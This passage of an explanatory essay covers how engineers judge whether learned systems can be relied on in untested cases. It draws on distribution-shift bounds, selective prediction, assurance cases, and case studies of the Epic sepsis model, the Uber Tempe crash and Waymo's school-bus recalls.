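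For sums larger than any in training, λ is zero if H includes addition, because addition is always right. But if H also includes quus, D is 1, because the two rules agree on all the small sums and none of the larger ones. The bound then allows an error rate of 100%. With the rewritten returns policy, D is zero because the messages haven't changed. But if the new policy reverses the right answer to 40% of them, any rule must get each of those messages wrong under either the old policy or the new one. λ is therefore at least 0.4, which can't be detected from the unlabelled messages.

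Garg and colleagues prove a more general limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022). Without assumptions about how new cases differ from familiar ones, no method can determine a system's accuracy on the new cases from labelled familiar cases and unlabelled new ones. For example, two possible worlds could have the same training data and the same new requests, all unlike the old ones. In one world, the system's yes-or-no answers to the new requests are right 90% of the time. In the other, the correct answer to every new request is reversed, so the system is right 10% of the time. Any estimation method receives the same data in both worlds and gives the same estimate, which must be off by at least 40 percentage points in one of them.

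The system's confidence can't be used to determine which of the two worlds we are in, because it too is the same in both. Garg and colleagues still use confidence to estimate accuracy on new cases. Their method picks a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar answers above it equals the system's accuracy on familiar cases, then takes the share of new answers above that threshold as the estimated accuracy. They report that its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method works when confidence and accuracy fall together, an assumption about the shift that can be tested only with labelled new cases.

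### Answering only when confident

A system can answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and refer other cases to a person. This is called selective prediction, and Lawal and colleagues trace its use in deep networks to 2017 work by Geifman and El-Yaniv. The developer uses labelled cases to choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among answered cases below a target with high probability. For example, if a system with a fixed threshold answers 300 cases in a row correctly, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below 1%, because a true rate of 1% or more would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

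That figure carries over if the new cases come from the same distribution. If the mix of cases changes, the figure depends on which cases the threshold removes. Suppose two systems each answer 90% of ordinary requests and get 1% of those answers wrong. Both are wrong on every exception they answer. One is as confident about exceptions as about ordinary requests, while the other is usually less confident about exceptions and refers them to staff. As before, exceptions rise from 2% of requests to 40%.

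| Exceptions the system answers | Error rate at 2% exceptions | Error rate at 40% exceptions | Requests answered at 40% exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.0% | 40.6% | 90% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.7% | 54% |

The second system's error rate barely rises because it answers fewer requests. The first system still answers 90% of requests, so the shop can't detect the problem from its answer rate.

Under covariate shift, if no kind of request becomes more than B times as common among the answered cases, the error rate can't become more than B times as high. For the first system, B is 20, so the error rate can't exceed about 60%. There is no such limit if the system answers some kind of request that never appeared in calibration.

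The shop needs labelled exceptions to find out which system it has. Suppose its 1,000 calibration cases include 20 exceptions and the system refers all 20 to staff. The shop can then conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the system answers less than about 14% of exceptions. If the system answered 14% of them, its error rate would reach about 10% once exceptions made up 40% of requests.

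## How do engineers justify relying on a system in untested cases?

Engineers have to decide whether to deploy a system before anyone has thought of every exception it might meet. They limit where it may operate, monitor it while it runs, plan for its failures and write an argument that these precautions are enough. The public records of three deployments show the problems these precautions must address.

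### A sepsis alarm at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, gives each patient a risk score and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Its developer reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right.

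The new hospital may not explain the whole difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, while the researchers used a definition they considered clinically meaningful. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of different patients from the effect of a different definition.

This was a mild case of novelty from unfamiliar inputs. The patients and the hospital's record-keeping differed from those in the model's training data, though each patient may have looked ordinary individually. The only confidence signal on record is the risk score, which was poorly calibrated, according to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

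Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 at four health systems, but also many false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once and 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. The lower figure is more relevant to a nurse who has to act on an individual score.

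### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gave its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019), but the software could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk (IEEE Spectrum, *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*). It kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". The investigators concluded that these changes left the system unable to predict her path correctly (quoted in Streetsblog, 2019).

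"Pedestrians cross at crosswalks" is a default rule, and Herzberg's crossing was an exception to it. Every experienced driver has seen people cross elsewhere, so the exception was new only to the software. The NTSB found that Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks contributed to the crash.

The investigators published the sequence of labels but not probabilities. The changing labels were still a usable warning, because a car could slow down for any unidentified object in its path.

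One crash can't show how often the system made this mistake, and this crash had other causes. The NTSB found that the operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to intervene, had been looking at her phone. The omission was also part of the system's design, so the crash is weak evidence about how far a learned rule generalizes.

### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

American drivers generally must stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights to let children on or off. In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around it, passing near children who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month, titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

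Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars follow a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The rule predated the fault, which began with an August 2025 release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

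The novelty in this case was an exception to a rule. The rule about keeping clear of priority vehicles should not apply when a school bus is letting children off, and the software didn't always make that exception. The cars had slowed or stopped for the buses, so the buses were probably familiar inputs.

Ordinary test driving would probably have missed the problem. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour over about seven weeks. According to NHTSA, the fleet drove roughly two million miles a week, so there was about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a new release would have a 92% chance of driving 100,000 test miles without a citation. Repeated encounters with stopped school buses would be a far better test.

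Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The question is the closest thing to a confidence signal on record in this case, and the car sent it at the right moment, but the assistant answered it incorrectly.

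On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported that the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The inquiry was still under way on 20 November.

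These records don't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer claimed that they are better, according to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning. A fair comparison needs data on how often each kind of driver met a stopped school bus, which the incident counts don't include. Waymo's recall report also didn't establish whether the faulty prediction came from a learned component.

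### Limiting where the system operates

An operating domain is the set of conditions in which a developer claims a system works. For a car, it might specify types of road, weather and times of day. Engineers usually call it the operational design domain, a term defined in the voluntary standard SAE J3016. Another voluntary standard, ISO 34503, sets out how to describe one. Some authorities make the domain compulsory. Waymo needed approval from California's Department of Motor Vehicles for an expanded domain, which it received in November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

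A developer can restrict where and when a system operates much faster than it can retrain the system. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that when Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads, Waymo's interim remedy was to keep them out of conditions that made flooding on faster roads more likely. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when pupils were travelling to and from school, a restriction that a car can follow using only a clock.

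Other restrictions work only if the system can recognise the excluded condition. Waymo's cars sometimes entered closed construction zones on freeways at speed, partly because they failed to recognise the zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). An instruction to avoid construction zones does not help a car that fails to recognise them. Waymo had to restrict freeway driving instead, which is easy to enforce but also rules out many safe journeys. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways after repeated incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

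### Noticing a departure and responding safely

A runtime monitor checks during use whether the system is still inside its domain. It may compare a simple measurement with a limit or use one of the novelty detectors described earlier. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for a monitor that checks both the range and the distribution of the inputs and informs the user. The paper is guidance, so a manufacturer may propose another method, but it must still get the aircraft certified. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications for trustworthy AI, again with non-binding means of compliance.

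European Union Regulation 2022/1426 requires manufacturers of fully automated road vehicles to define the operating domain. The vehicle must detect when it is about to leave that domain and bring itself to a safe state, usually by stopping. The United States has no equivalent federal approval before a driverless car goes into service.

A monitor is only useful if something safe happens next. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of departures from the domain, and the fallback works in 95% of those. The share of departures that nothing controls is

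0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%

The calculation assumes that the fallback's success rate is known, but that rate is hard to estimate because departures are rare. People make poor fallbacks when they seldom have to act, like the operator in Tempe, or when they must answer quickly from a distance. In Austin, the car had stopped safely, and the remote assistant's answer set it moving again. A safer design could keep the car stopped as long as its sensors detected an extended stop arm, whatever the assistant answered.

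For the sepsis model, the fallback is the staff's ordinary observation of patients. Frequent false alarms can weaken it by taking up their time.

### Checking each site and reporting failures

Results varied for both versions of the sepsis model, which is a good reason for every hospital to test a system on its own patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many kinds of medical software before sale, but its advice on how to test learned systems is not binding. Its January 2025 draft guidance on device software that uses AI recommends test data that represent the intended patients and a plan for monitoring performance after release. Another guidance describes how a manufacturer can get planned changes to a model authorised in advance, so that it doesn't have to submit a new application for each one. Neither guidance requires hospitals to run their own tests.

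Reporting duties are often stricter. Medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. American vehicle manufacturers must report safety defects to NHTSA, and companies that run automated vehicles must report many crashes. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026).

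Crash reports miss dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. None of the school-bus incidents behind the 2025 recall involved a collision, and NHTSA opened its investigation because of a news story. Hospitals have a similar problem with missed diagnoses, because reviewing alerts can't reveal patients who never triggered one. To find such cases, someone has to review a sample of those the system did not flag.

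### Arguing that a system is safe enough

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for automated vehicles, is built around such a case.

People who want to release a system may collect only evidence in its favour. To counter this, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015) has engineers list reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and try to remove them. It uses Pollock's rebutting and undercutting defeaters and adds undermining ones, which cast doubt on the evidence itself. Confidence grows as the engineers remove defeaters.

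Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) sets a more demanding standard called indefeasibility, which requires engineers to search thoroughly enough to be sure that no remaining doubt would change the decision. If a doubt, or "defeater", turns out to be mistaken, the assurance case should record why, so that later reviewers don't have to investigate it again.

Suppose a hospital wants to use a classifier that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays, so that doctors see those patients sooner. The hospital claims that the classifier will miss at most 10% of collapsed lungs. As evidence, it has 61 of its own X-rays showing a collapsed lung, of which the classifier found 59. If the true miss rate were 10%, a result this good would occur just under 5% of the time, so the test supports the claim with 95% confidence. The hospital then looks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could be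 wrong.

| Doubt | Kind | What the hospital finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from a trial period contradict the claim | Rebutting | 1 miss in 15 cases | Removed |
| The labels on the 61 X-rays are wrong | Undermining | Two radiologists who had not seen the classifier's answers confirm all 61 | Removed |
| The 61 patients differ from those who need the classifier | Undercutting | 40 of them already had a chest drain | Remains |

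A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. The tube shows up on the X-ray, so a classifier for collapsed lungs may learn to look for it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a real case in 2020, in which the classifier did much worse on patients without drains.

Suppose both misses were among the 21 patients without drains. Their miss rate of 2/21, or 9.5%, seems to fit the claim, but with so few patients, the hospital can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 27%. Restricting the claim to patients with drains would be of little use, because their doctors already know about the collapsed lung. A better plan is to test 40 more patients without drains. If the classifier detects the collapsed lung in all 40, it will have missed 2 of 61 untreated patients, and the original calculation will apply to the patients who most need the diagnosis.

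Goodenough and colleagues would count two of the three defeaters as removed. This count is a useful record of progress, but it doesn't mean the claim is 67% likely to be true, because the remaining defeater could be enough to invalidate it. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's standard, the hospital shouldn't rely on the classifier yet.

The hospital would also have missed the problem if nobody had thought of drains. Reviewers who gain nothing from the release make such oversights less likely, but nobody can prove that a list of doubts is complete.

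### When the description misses what matters

An operating domain is described in words, and a learned system may respond to something the description leaves out. "X-rays of adults at this hospital" covers patients with and without drains. "Adult inpatients" would have covered both the patients the sepsis model learned from and its patients in Michigan. Both systems can stay inside their stated domains and still be far from their training data in a way that affects their answers.

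One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned junctions where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed a police officer's directions, but something then briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The description "a junction with an officer directing traffic" was accurate throughout, but it left out whether the car could still see the officer.

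One response is to also describe the domain in terms of the system's inputs and internal activations, which is why EASA asks for a check on the distribution of inputs as well as their range. Monitoring the network's activations may detect a difference that nobody has described. But it may also miss the difference that matters, as happened with detectors that were better at finding red ink than black. Staff also need a description they can follow, and a radiographer can't identify which patients to avoid from an instruction about unusual activations.

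Testing the system at each site is a stronger reply, because it measures how accurate the answers are even if nobody knows what the system responds to. Michigan's researchers could measure the sepsis model's poor performance without first explaining it. But a test covers only cases common enough to appear in the sample, and it has to be repeated when the hospital buys a new scanner or the developer changes the software.

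Neither reply helps much with exceptions. Any sensible description of a robotaxi's domain includes stopped school buses, but a test drive may include very few of them. Engineers can look for such exceptions by taking the rules in pairs and asking which to follow when they conflict. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, which a team could review in a few weeks. One pair would be "stay stopped for a school bus" and "don't block a priority vehicle." This method works for rules that engineers have written down, but if a rule exists only in a network's parameters, they first have to find out what it is.
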